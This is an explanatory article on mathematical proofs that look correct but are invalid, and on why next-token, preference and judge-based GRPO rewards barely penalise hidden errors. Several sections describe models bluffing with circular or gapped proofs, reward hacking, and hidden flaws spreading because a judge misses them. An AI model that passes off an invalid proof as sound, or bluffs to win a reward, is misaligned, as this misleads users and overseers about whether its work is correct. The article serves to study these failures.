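# Incorrect Mathematical Proofs That Look Correct, and Why Training Rewards Struggle to Penalise Them

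## What makes a proof correct, and how an incorrect one can look right

A mathematical proof derives a statement, step by step, from assumptions and results already proved. It is valid if every step follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or a correctly applied known result, and the argument ends in the statement to be proved. A single step that does not follow makes the proof invalid, even if the rest is sound. Invalid proofs that look valid have long been used as exercises, and Euclid is traditionally credited with a book of them, now lost.

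Such proofs became a practical problem for artificial intelligence when language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on large collections of it) began to write mathematics. Developers train these models partly by rewarding outputs that score well. If the scoring procedure cannot distinguish a valid proof from a well-written invalid one, training rewards both.

### Formal and informal proofs

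Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition of proof that David Hilbert introduced about a hundred years ago. A formal proof is a finite list of formal statements in which every entry either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier entries by a single rule: once the list contains A and also "A implies B", B may come next. The last entry is the theorem. A small list of this shape, with lines 1, 2 and 4 in the role of axioms, runs as follows:

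1. n is divisible by 4.
2. If n is divisible by 4, then n is even.
3. n is even. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If n is even, then n² is even.
5. n² is even. (From 3 and 4.)

Someone who knew no arithmetic could check this list. For each line, they would check whether it is a permitted starting point and, if not, look for the two earlier lines that produce it. The work is mechanical, so a program such as the proof assistant Lean can do it.

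Nesterov remarks that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article whose proofs keep strictly to Hilbert's system. Mathematicians instead write informal proofs, which mix prose with formulas and leave out steps that the intended reader can supply. For example, a textbook may say "since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8" and go on. The reader fills the gap by writing n as 2k + 1, so that n² − 1 equals 4k(k + 1), and noticing that one of k and k + 1 must be even. Leaving this out is not an error, and it keeps the proof short enough to read.

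The link between the two forms is a promise that the author could fill in the gaps if challenged. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) attribute mathematicians' unusual agreement about which arguments are valid to the fact that anyone may in principle insist on more detail, until each step is a plain application of an axiom or a rule of logic. Their example is Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, contradict each other. Almost nobody expected this to be true, but critics could settle the matter by pointing to a subtle flaw in one place, without relying on reputation. Nelson acknowledged the flaw and withdrew his claim.

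In practice, few readers ask for a fully formal proof. Klowden and Tao estimate that turning a written proof into a form that a machine can check typically takes five to ten times as long as writing it did, and they describe minor and major mistakes in the published literature as common. Readers tend to accept an argument without much scrutiny if its conclusion seems plausible, and to check surprising claims more carefully.

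### What a reader can see without checking

A proof's surface features are everything a reader can take in without checking an inference, including notation, layout, vocabulary, the names of famous theorems, length and a confident tone. Validity, however, depends on every step. If one step in a twenty-step proof is false and no one can repair it, the proof establishes only what came before that step.

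Changing the 8 to a 16 in the earlier sentence about odd numbers gives "Since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 16", which is false for n = 3 but has the same grammar, notation and tone. A reader who skips both calculations has no grounds for preferring one sentence to the other. An informal proof can look the same whether the author left out a step because it is easy or because it does not exist.

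When people write proofs, surface features give some evidence of correctness. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" that experienced mathematicians pick up from an argument well before they have checked its steps. It works because human authors with good intuition tend to write largely correct proofs, while those without it tend to leave enough superficial oddities to put a reader on guard. A language model can break this connection because its training pushes its output to look like correct human proofs. The text can then appear flawless while containing a mistake that a human mathematician would have unlearned early on. Klowden and Tao's example is the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Their account is an assessment by two people who use these tools in their own work, and they don't measure how often such mistakes happen. But the mechanism is plausible, and it removes the main reason why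 judging proofs by appearance used to be tolerable.

### All horses have the same colour

The best-known classroom example of an incorrect proof uses induction, a method for showing that a statement P(n) holds for every positive whole number n. A proof by induction establishes the base case, P(1), and the inductive step, that P(n + 1) holds whenever P(n) does. P(1) then gives P(2), P(2) gives P(3), and so on. George Pólya set a version of this example as an exercise in 1954. The version with horses goes like this.

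Let P(n) be the statement that in any group of n horses, all have the same colour. P(1) is true, since a single horse has the same colour as itself. Suppose P(n) is true, and take any group of n + 1 horses in a row. Leave out the last horse. The remaining n horses all have the same colour, by P(n). Put it back and leave out the first horse instead. The remaining n horses again all have the same colour. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so the first and last horses each match the middle ones, and all n + 1 horses have the same colour. By induction, all horses have the same colour.

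The base case is true. The inductive step uses P(n) correctly, twice. The trouble is in the phrase "the horses in the middle", as writing out the two groups for small n makes plain:

| n | First n horses | Last n horses | Horses in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | none |
| 2 | A, B | B, C | B |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, E | B, C, D |

The two groups share n − 1 horses. When n is 2 or more, they have at least one horse in common and the argument is sound, so if any two horses always had the same colour, any three would too, and so would any four. When n = 1, the groups share no horses. Su explains in *All Horses are the Same Color* that the step from one horse to two fails because the first horse and the last horse form separate groups with no overlap, so the argument gives no reason for their colours to match.

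The inductive step is correct in 999,999 of its first million instances and fails only at n = 1. Someone who tests the argument on a group of ten horses, or a hundred, will find no error because the step is valid at those sizes. The usual picture, a row of horses with three dots in the middle, makes the error harder to see. Meyer (2012), in the lecture slides *Bogus Induction*, blames the ellipsis because it suggests that there are horses where the dots are, although there are none for n = 1.

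Yet the single bad instance invalidates the whole proof. Induction starts from P(1) and derives each case from the one before it, but here the step from P(1) to P(2) fails. The proof therefore establishes only P(1), which is obvious. If someone could prove P(2), the rest of the text would prove the whole theorem without any changes.

Readers know that horses come in different colours, so they know this proof's conclusion is false and look for the mistake. When a theorem is unfamiliar, its conclusion doesn't alert them to a mistake in the proof, and a flawed proof of a true theorem has no false conclusion to notice.

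### Four common errors

Two papers catalogue the errors that language models make in proofs. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ten types and uses them to classify failures on 200 problems from school to undergraduate level. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten, for problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying examinations. Many of the errors on both lists would be familiar to anyone who has marked homework. Four of the types can be explained without advanced mathematics.

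A proof can go wrong by assuming its conclusion. Suppose the task is to prove that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive x. A student writes: "Let x + 1/x ≥ 2. Multiplying by x gives x² + 1 ≥ 2x, so (x − 1)² ≥ 0, which is true. This proves the claim." The student assumed the claim and derived a true statement, but a false claim can also lead to a true statement. The same method would prove that 1 = −1, since squaring both sides gives 1 = 1. Circular reasoning is harder to spot in longer proofs because the assumption is often equivalent to the conclusion but worded differently.

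An author can also apply a theorem without checking that its hypotheses hold. Guo and colleagues give the example of swapping a limit and an integral without first proving uniform convergence, a condition that permits the swap. Let f_n be the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals n between 0 and 1/n and equals 0 elsewhere. The area under each f_n is n × 1/n = 1, so the limit of the areas is 1. But at any fixed x, f_n(x) is eventually 0, so the limit function is 0 everywhere and the area under it is 0. Swapping the limit and the integral here would therefore give 1 = 0. The line that makes the swap looks the same as it would in a proof where the swap is allowed.

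A missing case is harder to notice, since there is no false sentence to find. Guo and colleagues describe a proof that divides functions into those that are always positive, always zero or always negative. Even if the proof treats all three cases perfectly, it omits functions that change sign.

In other proofs the author changes the problem without saying so, and what follows may be a valid proof of a different statement. For example, an author asked to show that an infinite series converges, meaning that its running totals settle towards a finite number, might show only that its terms shrink to zero. Every convergent series has this property, but so does 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose running totals grow beyond any bound. Kong and colleagues report a smaller change of the same sort, in which a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so left out all the large negative values of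 x.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

An error in a proof is fatal if the statement remains unproved unless someone rebuilds the argument, and recoverable if it is a slip or gap that a small correction can fix. Kong and colleagues use this distinction in their collection of 888 model-written proofs, each of which experts checked from beginning to end. One of their examples contains both kinds of error.

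The problem is to show that, among all smooth closed curves that do not cross themselves and enclose a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model's proof minimises the perimeter while holding the area fixed. It derives a condition that any shortest curve must satisfy, shows that a curve satisfying the condition bends equally at every point, and concludes that the curve is a circle. In step 5, it defines a direction perpendicular to the curve as pointing right but then uses a formula that requires it to point left, which gives the curvature the wrong sign. Since the proof needs only that the curvature is constant, correcting the sign changes nothing later on, and the experts marked the error as recoverable.

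The fatal error is in step 9, the conclusion. The argument shows that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The gap matters because the same form of argument "proves" that 1 is the largest positive whole number. If N is the largest, then N² cannot exceed N, and 1 is the only positive whole number for which that holds. The reasoning about N is valid, but there is no largest positive whole number. The theorem about the circle is true, so comparing the conclusion with the known answer would not reveal the gap.

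The example also shows why Kong and colleagues told their experts to keep checking after the first mistake, where annotators for some earlier collections had stopped. An expert who stopped at step 5 would have recorded a harmless sign error and missed the reason the proof fails.

The boundary between fatal and recoverable errors is partly a matter of judgement, and Kong and colleagues sent doubtful cases to further discussion. The circular proof about x + 1/x is close to that boundary. Its steps are all reversible, so a student can turn it into a valid three-line proof by starting from (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and reversing the order. The proof that 1 = −1 has the same structure but can't be repaired. Even a misplaced sign can be either fatal or recoverable. Klowden and Tao observe that one can invalidate a long calculation, but that a local error is more likely to be fixable without abandoning the plan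 if the proof has a clear strategy.

### The vocabulary of training and judging

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue a text, including a proof, in the style in which it began. This training measures how well the model's predictions match existing text and does not separately check whether a statement follows from the one before it.

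Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

Scores can come from a reward model trained on human preferences. People choose the better of two outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its prediction serves as the reward. For proofs, the usefulness of this score depends on whether those people checked the steps or judged the proof by how it looked.

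A final-answer reward depends only on whether the last number or expression is right, which a program can check easily. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and would earn the full reward. A guess can also be correct, which is why Kong and colleagues removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their collection. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so this kind of reward can't be used for them.

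A step-level reward scores each step of a solution separately. In principle it can penalise the sentence about the horses in the middle and credit the sentences around it, but someone or something must be able to assess each step. It suits omissions less well. A missing case has no sentence of its own, so the scorer has to attach the penalty elsewhere, as the experts did when they marked the missing existence proof at the concluding step.

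People cannot read every proof that a model produces in training, so developers often use a judge, a model that reads a proof and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a mark. A judge can go wrong by rejecting a valid proof or by accepting an invalid one, and two figures keep these failures apart. The acceptance rate is the share of valid proofs that the judge accepts. The rejection rate is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. (Kong and colleagues use the statistical names, true positive rate and true negative rate.)

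Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of valid proofs and rejects 40 per cent of invalid ones. Given 100 of each, it accepts 60 invalid proofs, and 135 of its 200 verdicts are right, or 67.5 per cent. Given 180 valid proofs and 20 invalid ones, it gets 179 verdicts right, or nearly 90 per cent, although it is no better at finding errors. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the mix of proofs is known. Kong and colleagues combine the two rates using their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), which is about 56 per cent for this judge and zero for one that accepts everything.

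Both rates also depend on what counts as a valid proof. Kong and colleagues label a proof correct only if the experts found no errors in it, not even recoverable ones. If a judge overlooks a harmless sign-convention error in an otherwise sound proof, they count that as accepting an incorrect proof.

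## Why common training rewards barely penalise a hidden error

A polished proof with one invalid step can receive little penalty at each common stage of training, for reasons that differ between stages. For each stage, a short calculation gives the size of the penalty and indicates which flaws go unpenalised.

### Predicting the next token

During the first stage of training, the penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of this penalty over all the training text.

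Suppose a model is trained on the textbook sentence "Since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8", and just before the last word it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 16, which would make the sentence false, a probability of 0.2. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Moving all of 16's probability to 8 would lower the penalty to −ln 0.8, or 0.22, a reduction of 0.29. If the next sentence begins with "Hence" and the model gives "Hence" and "Therefore" a probability of 0.5 each, the penalty for that word is 0.69, more than twice the reduction from ruling out the false statement. In a proof of 500 tokens with an average penalty of 0.5, the total is 250, and ruling out the false statement lowers it by about a tenth of one per cent.

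Small reductions in the penalty add up over millions of proofs, and models do learn a good deal of correct mathematics this way. But the false version is penalised only for how improbable its words are at that point in the text, so an invalid step in ordinary wording incurs little penalty.

Cleaner training text alone would not solve this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors that holds even if every training example is valid. The proof uses a mix of texts, half of them valid and half plausible errors picked at random, and classifies a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The rate at which the model produces errors is then at least about twice the misclassification rate, minus two corrections. The first is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right, and the second is small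 when the model's probabilities match actual frequencies around the threshold, which next-token training encourages.

Models rarely misspell because spelling mistakes are easy to tell from correct spelling. A model can't tell a stranger's true birthday from the other 364 dates if the true one never appeared in its training text. Invalid proof steps probably lie somewhere between these cases, because a rule separates them from valid steps but a model may fail to learn it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it gets at least half of the endings wrong. Modern models use far more text, but a step whose validity depends on a hypothesis two pages earlier poses a similar difficulty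 if the model doesn't connect the two.

The bound applies to models that have had only next-token training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed list and replying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor model of the text. Later training could in principle move a model toward this behaviour.

### Demski's puzzle

AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrongly expected that a model facing a proof beyond its ability would write a series of valid steps, perhaps with a few accidental slips, and fail to reach the conclusion. He explains his reasoning in the 2025 essay *Anti-Slop Interventions?* ("slop" is a disparaging word for low-quality material mass-produced by AI). Most proofs in the training text address a fairly broad audience, he reasoned, so a model that can fluently discuss the established mathematics of an area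 should have roughly the skill needed to write valid steps in it. He also thought that valid steps are a strong pattern, and that learning it helps a model predict the text.

When Demski gave models technical problems from his own research, they produced proofs that reached the conclusion and looked plausible at first glance, but one of the steps assumed what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. Errors in proofs by o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, took him even longer to find. He writes that he can think of several explanations for the failed prediction but is not sure which is correct.

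One explanation that fits the training objective is that models learn how published proofs end. A textbook proof nearly always ends with the theorem, and sound but unfinished attempts are seldom published. Once a model has written "We prove that X", it therefore has strong evidence about how the text ends and weaker evidence about the middle. If ten sound steps have not led to X, any continuation will be unusual. Jumping to X, or restating it as already known, is unusual only in its logic, so it can still read like a typical proof, whereas stopping short requires unusual wording. If the model gives the jump a probability of 0.3 and the admission that the proof is unfinished 0.001 (both invented figures), it will write the jump 300 times as often. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would account for the flaw that Demski kept finding.

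A commenter on the essay objected that AI that produces slop is more or less just AI that doesn't work very well, so there is nothing special to explain. Demski replied that he was worried about AI becoming convincing faster than it becomes truthful, and that he suspected current training methods encourage this. His evidence is one person's experience with models that are now well over a year old. Still, if the models were merely weak, they would leave proofs unfinished as readily as they cheat, and he reports mostly cheating.

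Demski also suggests a test. A colleague had predicted that a later model, o3-pro, would still make subtle errors, but that Demski would need a team of mathematicians to find them. Demski disagreed, because a good proof is one that can be verified. He could ask the model for a version that a machine can check, and count the proof as a failure if the model could not supply one. The decision would then not depend on a reader's impression. The standard is severe, because a valid proof fails if the model can't formalise it. This could happen often, given Klowden and Tao's estimate that formalising a proof takes five to ten times the original effort.

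### Choosing between two proofs

A reward model trained on human preferences can penalise a bad step only if raters notice it often enough.

Suppose a rater compares a valid proof in plain prose with a flawed proof in polished prose. The rater spots the flaw with probability d and chooses the valid proof. Otherwise, the rater judges by the writing and chooses the polished proof with probability q. The flawed proof therefore wins with probability (1 − d)q, and it wins most comparisons when this exceeds 1/2.

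Suppose raters catch the flaw 30 per cent of the time (d = 0.3) and, when they miss it, prefer the more polished flawed proof 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8). The flawed proof then wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of comparisons. The two proofs win equally often when (1 − d) × 0.8 = 0.5, which gives d = 0.375. In general, this threshold is d = 1 − 1/(2q). It is 0.17 for raters with a mild preference for polish (q = 0.6), 0.44 for those with a strong one (q = 0.9), and never more than 0.5. Raters who catch more than half of the flaws will therefore favour the valid proof, however strongly they prefer polish.

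That is harder to achieve than it may sound. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, one of them bad, and a rater always recognises a bad step on checking it. Checking six steps at random gives d = 0.3, but the rater has to check eight before the valid proof starts to win. The result is the same if three raters in ten check every step and the other seven check none, because d still averages 0.3 and the seven outvote the three.

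The reward model scores the flawed proof higher even though its win rate is only 56 per cent. In the usual design, the difference between two outputs' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. Odds of 56 to 44 give the flawed proof a score 0.24 higher. Over a long training run, a small gap that consistently favours flawed proofs is enough to shift the model towards such proofs.

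By the same arithmetic, preference training helps when a proof has more than one flaw. If the polished proof contains two separate flaws and the rater spots each with probability 0.3, the chance of spotting at least one is 0.51, and the proof wins only 39 per cent of comparisons. Such raters would push a model away from careless proofs and towards proofs with one well-hidden error.

These values of d and q are illustrative. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the direction of the effect, though for answers in general rather than for proofs. It reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

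### One reward for the whole solution

A final-answer reward does away with the rater, so polish no longer helps. The difficulty is in how the reward reaches the individual steps.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets out group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which now underlies most openly available reasoning models. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. Training compares each reward with the group's average to get the attempt's advantage. It then makes the attempt's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in the attempt has the same advantage, including the tokens of an invalid step.

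A final-answer reward suits problems such as finding the largest possible product of two non-negative numbers that add up to 2. An attempt might read, "By symmetry, the extreme value occurs when the two numbers are equal. So both are 1, and the product is 1." The answer is correct, but the first sentence is not a valid inference, since it would also give 1 as the smallest possible product, which is actually 0. A program that compares only final answers gives this attempt the full reward, so training makes the invalid symmetry argument more likely along with the rest of the attempt.

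Before any rescaling, a step's average credit over many attempts is the success rate of the attempts that contain it minus the success rate of all attempts. If attempts that appeal to symmetry get the right answer 70 per cent of the time and all attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, the invalid sentence receives an average credit of 0.1. Training discourages it only on sets of problems where it leads to wrong answers more often than the alternatives do. By the same rule, every valid step in a careful derivation that ends in an arithmetic error receives a negative advantage.

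Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, treats the intended reward as a choice. The attempt above deserves its reward if the aim is correct answers, but if the aim is valid reasoning, it is a false positive (incorrect work that the checker rewarded). *DRA-GRPO* (2025) criticises research on mathematical reasoning for mostly aiming at correct answers by default, with tests and rewards that largely ignore whether the reasoning is correct.

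Step-level rewards distribute the credit differently. In the version in DeepSeekMath, a model scores every step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose a solution has four steps and only the third is invalid, with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5:

| Step | Score | Advantage of its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
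| 3 (invalid) | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Step 3, the invalid step, now has the lowest advantage. Step 2 was sound, but its advantage is also reduced because it leads up to the error. This result depends on the scoring model having detected the error. If it had given step 3 a score of +0.5 as well, the invalid step would have received credit too.

### A judge's verdict within a group

Suppose a judge assigns the reward instead, giving 1 to each proof it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. A model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and all 16 are flawed, but the judge accepts 4 of them.

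GRPO in its original form subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for each of the 4 accepted proofs and 0 for the other 12, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted proof therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected proof has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Although none of the 16 proofs is valid, training makes the four accepted ones more likely, errors included, and reinforces them as strongly as if they were correct.

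Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare events. If the judge had accepted just one of the 16 proofs, that proof's advantage would have been +3.87 and the others' −0.26. Some variants omit the division, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses the family in terms of this one choice. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits it, following what it calls recent practice. With four acceptances in 16, the accepted proofs would then get +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25. These advantages are smaller but have the same signs as before, because the calculation still uses only the judge's verdicts.

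A stricter judge that rejected all 16 would do less damage, but it would not penalise the flaws either. Every reward would equal the group mean, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) defines the advantages in such groups as zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The method penalises a flawed proof only if the judge gave another proof in the same group a higher reward.

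If one of the 16 attempts is replaced with a valid proof that the judge accepts, and the judge still accepts four flawed ones, all five accepted proofs have an advantage of +1.48. Flawed proofs therefore receive four fifths of the total positive advantage.

How much harm this does over a training run depends on why the judge accepted those four. If its mistakes were random, different flaws would benefit in the next group, and the pushes would tend to cancel out. If the four flaws share a feature that the judge tends to overlook, the pushes accumulate. Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to sort the studies in their survey and note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

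There is some reason to expect the second case with proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh, an OpenAI model at a very high effort setting, accepted 112 flawed proofs, and Kong and colleagues classified 74 of them as containing reasoning errors. That category includes the circular arguments that Demski kept finding, but also unjustified leaps, false claims and calculation mistakes, and the count does not separate them.

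### Why admitting failure does not pay

A model that can't solve a problem could say so, or prove what it can and state what is missing. Under an accept-or-reject reward, either response gets 0. In the group above, its advantage would be −0.58, the same as for a flawed proof that the judge catches. A flawed proof that the judge misses gets +1.73, so bluffing is never worse than either honest response and is sometimes better.

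Kalai and colleagues prove the general version of this. When grading gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They compare this to students bluffing in written exams. Of the ten widely used language model tests they examined, nine grade this way, including the mathematics problem sets MATH and Omni-MATH. Language models do some of the grading, so an incorrect bluff will occasionally score as correct.

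The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. If an answer is correct with probability c, its expected score is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

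For answers that a program can check, this gives honesty the highest expected score. With a judge, c becomes the probability that the judge accepts the proof, not the probability that the proof is valid. Under a penalty of 1, a bluff that passes 27 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.27 − 0.73, or −0.46, so admitting failure is better. But a flaw that the judge misses 95 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or +0.5, even under a penalty of 9. Raising the penalty therefore discourages the errors that the judge usually catches, but the best-hidden ones still have a positive expected score.

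A heavy penalty also causes a problem early in training. A model that solves one problem in twenty loses points on average by trying under a penalty of 1, even if the judge is perfect. It may learn to give up on problems it could have learned to solve.

### How many accepted proofs are valid

A judge's mistakes matter most when valid proofs are rare. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5-xhigh had an acceptance rate of 78.9 per cent and a rejection rate of 73.3 per cent. It therefore accepted 26.7 per cent of invalid proofs. Applied to 1,000 attempts, the same rates give these results:

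| Valid attempts | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 395 | 134 | 75% |
| 200 | 158 | 214 | 42% |
| 50 | 39 | 254 | 13% |

Every row uses the same judge, whose acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 78.9/26.7, or about 3. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 3:4 when one attempt in five is valid, and from 1:19 to about 3:19 when one in twenty is. Harder problems produce fewer valid attempts, so the developer can trust an acceptance least on the problems where the model has most to learn.

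If only one attempt in twenty is valid, a judge with the same acceptance rate for valid proofs would need to reject about 99.5 per cent of invalid ones for nine in ten accepted proofs to be valid.

The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same in the training run as in the test, but they may not be. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which repeated verdicts had disagreed, whereas a training run also produces many obviously bad attempts that any judge would reject. Two other projects had people check the proofs a judge had accepted, and they found better results than those in the lower rows of the table. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level mathematics, models correctly proved only 7 to 12.3 per cent of the lemmas, yet human experts agreed with 67 to 83 per cent of the judge's acceptances. Together, these figures imply that the judge was at least 14 times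 as likely to accept a valid proof as an invalid one. *LemmaBench* also reports that its judges tend to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), on theoretical computer science, asks three separate runs of GPT-5.5 for a verdict and accepts a proof if at least two approve. One of its authors reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That result would be very unlikely if only 42 per cent of accepted proofs were valid, but the sample is so small that it would still occur about one time in twenty if 74 per cent were valid. The proofs also came from a strong model that had already revised its work in discussion with a checker, so valid attempts may have been common before the judge saw them. The result is therefore little evidence of how the same judge would perform with a weaker prover.

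### What a judge better than chance still achieves

Training on such a judge need not make proofs worse, even though the table shows that most of what it rewards is invalid. With one valid attempt in five, the average reward over all attempts is 0.37. Valid proofs receive 0.789 on average and invalid ones 0.267. Invalid proofs receive more of the total reward only because there are four times as many of them. After normalisation (the standard deviation is 0.48), the average advantage is +0.86 for a valid proof and −0.22 for an invalid one, so training makes each invalid proof less likely on average.

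Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this leads in an idealised model of GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts that are invalid. Let J be the probability that the judge accepts a valid attempt minus the probability that it accepts an invalid one, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of invalid attempts then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

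where η sets the speed of training. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and a less accurate judge only makes this slower. If J is zero, training has no direction. If J is negative, invalid attempts take over. For the judge in the table, J is 0.789 − 0.267, or 0.52, so on this account the model should improve.

In the group of 16 where every attempt was flawed, p equals 1, so the right-hand side of the formula is zero and p does not change, however good the judge is. Training of this kind can make valid proofs more frequent only if the model sometimes finds one.

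The important assumption is that the judge accepts every invalid proof with the same probability. Suppose instead that the flaws come in two kinds, visible ones that the judge accepts 5 per cent of the time and hidden ones that it accepts 85 per cent of the time. A mixture with 27 per cent hidden flaws gives the same overall figure of 26.7 per cent, so a test that reports only the two rates could not tell the two judges apart. The advantages are very different:

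| Attempt | Number per 1,000 | Share the judge accepts | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 200 | 78.9% | +0.86 |
| Visible flaw | 583 | 5% | −0.67 |
| Hidden flaw | 217 | 85% | +0.99 |

Training suppresses proofs with visible flaws. The share of valid proofs rises for a while, but the share with hidden flaws rises faster. Once the visible flaws are gone, the judge accepts 85 per cent of the remaining invalid proofs and 78.9 per cent of the valid ones, so J has become negative even though the judge is the same. If the judge instead accepted 70 per cent of proofs with hidden flaws, their share would still grow at first, because 0.70 is well above the average reward of 0.37. It would fall only after the average reward passed 0.70.

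On this picture, the rejection rate should fall as the prover improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case outside reinforcement learning in which a judge's rejection rate dropped from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the solutions became stronger. Their survey concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to stagnation or collapse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives an example of the milder case, in which the peak score was 0.892 when each kind of error occurred 5 per cent of the time and 0.869 at 30 per cent.

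Models don't always learn to exploit a weakness in the checker, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed models trained on programming tests that were too lenient and found that the share of incorrect programs that passed stayed level or fell. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built a fault into a checker so that a particular word earned the reward regardless of the answer. Training collapsed when the fault worked every time, but when it worked half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally, as the calculation would suggest for a trick that earns the reward less often than correct work does.

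## When checking a proof is easier than finding one

A judge that accepts a quarter of all flawed proofs may simply be a poor judge. One general argument that much better judges should be possible is that checking a proof is easier than finding it. If so, a developer could train a model to find proofs that no judge could have found, and still penalise the invalid ones.

The argument is strongest for formal proofs. If every line names the earlier lines it relies on, a program can check the proof in time roughly proportional to its length, but finding the proof may take a vast search. Suppose ten moves are available at each point and the shortest proof has 20 steps. Checking that proof takes 20 short comparisons. Finding it could mean trying all 10²⁰ sequences of that length, which would take a computer about 3,200 years at a billion sequences per second.

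Nobody has proved that the search must be this slow. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains that the P versus NP question can be stated as whether some method can prove every theorem in polynomial time. Here, polynomial time means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the theorem's shortest proof. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

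In debates about AI, this idea appears as the slogan "verification is easier than generation", which *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* links to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that the slogan holds only among problems chosen because their solutions are easy to check. Its counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Logicians designed formal proofs to be easy to check, which is not true of informal proofs.

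### Filling the gaps

Suppose the full version of an informal proof has 12 steps, with ten possible moves at each. The checker's work depends on how much of it the author wrote down:

| What the author wrote | Most the checker may have to try |
|---|---|
| All 12 steps, with reasons | 12 comparisons |
| Every third step | 4 × 10³ = 4,000 sequences |
| Every sixth step | 2 × 10⁶ = 2 million sequences |
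| Only the theorem | 10¹² sequences |

In the last row, checking the proof means finding it.

Mathematicians fill most gaps in a proof from experience, but experience helps little when the missing steps amount to a new result. An extreme case is a proof containing the line "clearly, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". This is Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A mathematician would recognise it and object, but they might overlook an equally difficult claim from an unfamiliar field.

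Invalid steps can take longer to check than valid ones. A single counterexample refutes a false claim, but if the claim is true and the author has no proof of it, no counterexample exists. A checker who has failed to fill the gap after a week can't tell whether filling it is impossible or would take two weeks.

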